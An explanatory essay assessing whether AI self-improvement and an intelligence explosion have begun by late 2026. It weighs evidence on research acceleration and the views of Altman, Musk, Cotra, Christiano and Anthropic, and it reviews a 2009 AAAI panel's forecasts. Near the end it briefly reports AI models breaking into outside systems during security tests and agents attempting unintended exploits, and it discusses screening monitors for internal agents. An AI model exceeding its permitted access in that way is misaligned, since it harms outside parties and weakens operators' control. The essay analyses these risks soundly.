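In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond these modest results. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, lists three problems from famous collections that AI had solved or helped solve that year. A mathematician and Claude found a counterexample to one of them, the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed. Six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were still open then. By the end of November, AI had helped solve two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers.

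Machines that settle such questions surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of research, which meets the first half of Good's description in one field. An intelligence explosion also requires that the results make the next machine better, and a theorem about fluids does not do that.

The August note also covers discoveries that could in turn improve AI. It tracks seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware. None shows a clear acceleration. AI systems had contributed five improvements to the language-model training record, but these made up a fairly small share of progress. Reports of security flaws in software, by contrast, rose sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026.

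The difference may depend on how easily someone can check an answer. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a security flaw either lets an attacker in or doesn't. Testing a new training method takes long, expensive experiments with noisy results, and noise misled people about the models' work in Epoch AI's experiment. The August note also suggests that people may have spent more money on looking for security flaws, and that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. If secrecy is the reason, the public record understates how strong the loop already is.

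Even when AI does most of the work in AI research, the part left to people can limit how fast the research goes. Suppose that machines do nine-tenths of a project ten times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project goes about five times as fast as it would with people alone. If the machines' share took no time at all, it would still go only ten times as fast. For the project to go any faster, machines must take over the last tenth, which at present includes choosing what to work on and deciding which results to believe.

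A doubling of research speed is also consistent with very different futures. If a year's progress at the old pace is one unit, research that now runs twice as fast produces two units a year. Later progress depends on how each further unit changes the pace.

| Effect of each further unit on the pace | Progress after one year | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 units | Two units every year |
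| Raises it by 10% | 2.1 units | Infinite after 5½ years |
| Doubles it | Infinite | – |

The third case would be obvious within months. The first two would differ by only a tenth of a unit after a year, which no existing test could detect, although one is steady progress and the other would keep accelerating until something stopped it. Delays for manufacturing and experiments would keep either of the last two rows from actually reaching infinity.

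The public record doesn't yet show whether AI progress is accelerating because machines are improving other machines. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability gained only 6 points a year. Epoch AI also compared straight lines with hyperbolic and other curves on four measures of capability, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models. A new technique like this can speed up progress without any machine improving another. METR's evidence from unreleased models suggests a further acceleration that is more likely to come from AI itself.

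### Who thinks the singularity has begun

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". Elon Musk went further in January 2026, writing on X that "we have entered the Singularity". Neither gave a test that would show whether he was right. Both run or own companies that gain when people believe AI is about to transform everything.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on METR's assessment, concludes that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within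 a year. That condition separates the first row of the last table from the third.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until control and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026). Neither Cotra nor Christiano says the decisive change has already happened. Mowshowitz, who finds the outlook grim, thinks AI self-improvement is possible in 2027.

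Others reject the claim. Owen and Bye write that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast. Anthropic says "We are not there yet" about AI that fully builds its own successor, and does not regard such AI as inevitable. Its denial is more credible than Musk's announcement because the company has a commercial interest in appearing advanced.

If "singularity" broadly means a point after which human affairs cannot continue as people know them, the claim is premature, because people still choose what AI companies build and can still stop it. But someone living through the start of an intelligence explosion might see much the same evidence as in 2026. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. It calls the existing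 evidence insufficient, partly because almost all of it comes from what companies choose to release.

### The 2009 panel's record

The AAAI panel was most accurate about the dangers it thought were near. It warned of programs that would study their targets and then do costly damage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most steps in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The attackers chose the targets, but Claude examined the victims' networks, found weaknesses and sorted through stolen data, much as the panel had described.

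The panel's members also worried that criminals might use convincing synthetic voices. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants, including the firm's finance chief, were computer-generated imitations.

The third warning concerned machines that seem to care about people. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. She blamed one of the chatbots for the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after forming an intense attachment to it. A lawsuit doesn't prove that the chatbot was responsible, but courts and parents now faced the panel's question about what happens to people who confide in such machines.

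The panel deserves credit for the detail of these successful forecasts but not for their timing, since it gave no dates. In 2009 it was harder to predict that criminals would use AI to imitate voices and study individual victims than to predict that they would use it at all, which is a safe prediction about any new technology.

The panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion has also proved right so far, but this was a fairly easy test to pass. If a panel member in 2009 had put the chance of an explosion by 2026 at 1 per cent and a critic had put it at 20 per cent, both would have expected none. The member would have given the actual outcome a probability of 99 per cent and the critic 80 per cent, so the outcome would favour the member only slightly.

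The panel's apparent reason for doubting an intelligence explosion has held up much worse than the doubt itself. The chairs had described AI's progress as graceful and often disappointing, which was fair in 2009. That description does not fit a field in which machines help to solve Millennium Prize problems and may already have doubled the speed of research at a leading company. Someone who still thinks an explosion is unlikely now needs a different argument, such as diminishing returns or the cost of experiments.

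The result on control is mixed. People have not lost control of AI on a large scale. But in 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and Epoch AI reported that AI agents had attempted exploits on its website during another organisation's test. The agents acted in ways that their operators had neither intended nor prevented. People discovered these incidents and could still stop the systems, so they were not the loss of control that the panel doubted.

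In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The panel's first recommendation, for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, has proved more useful than its reassurance. According to figures Anthropic published and Reuters reported, about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Screening blocked over 20,000 of their more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly one in 47,000. No human staff could inspect a billion decisions a month, so people's control over these agents depends on whether the screening is reliable.
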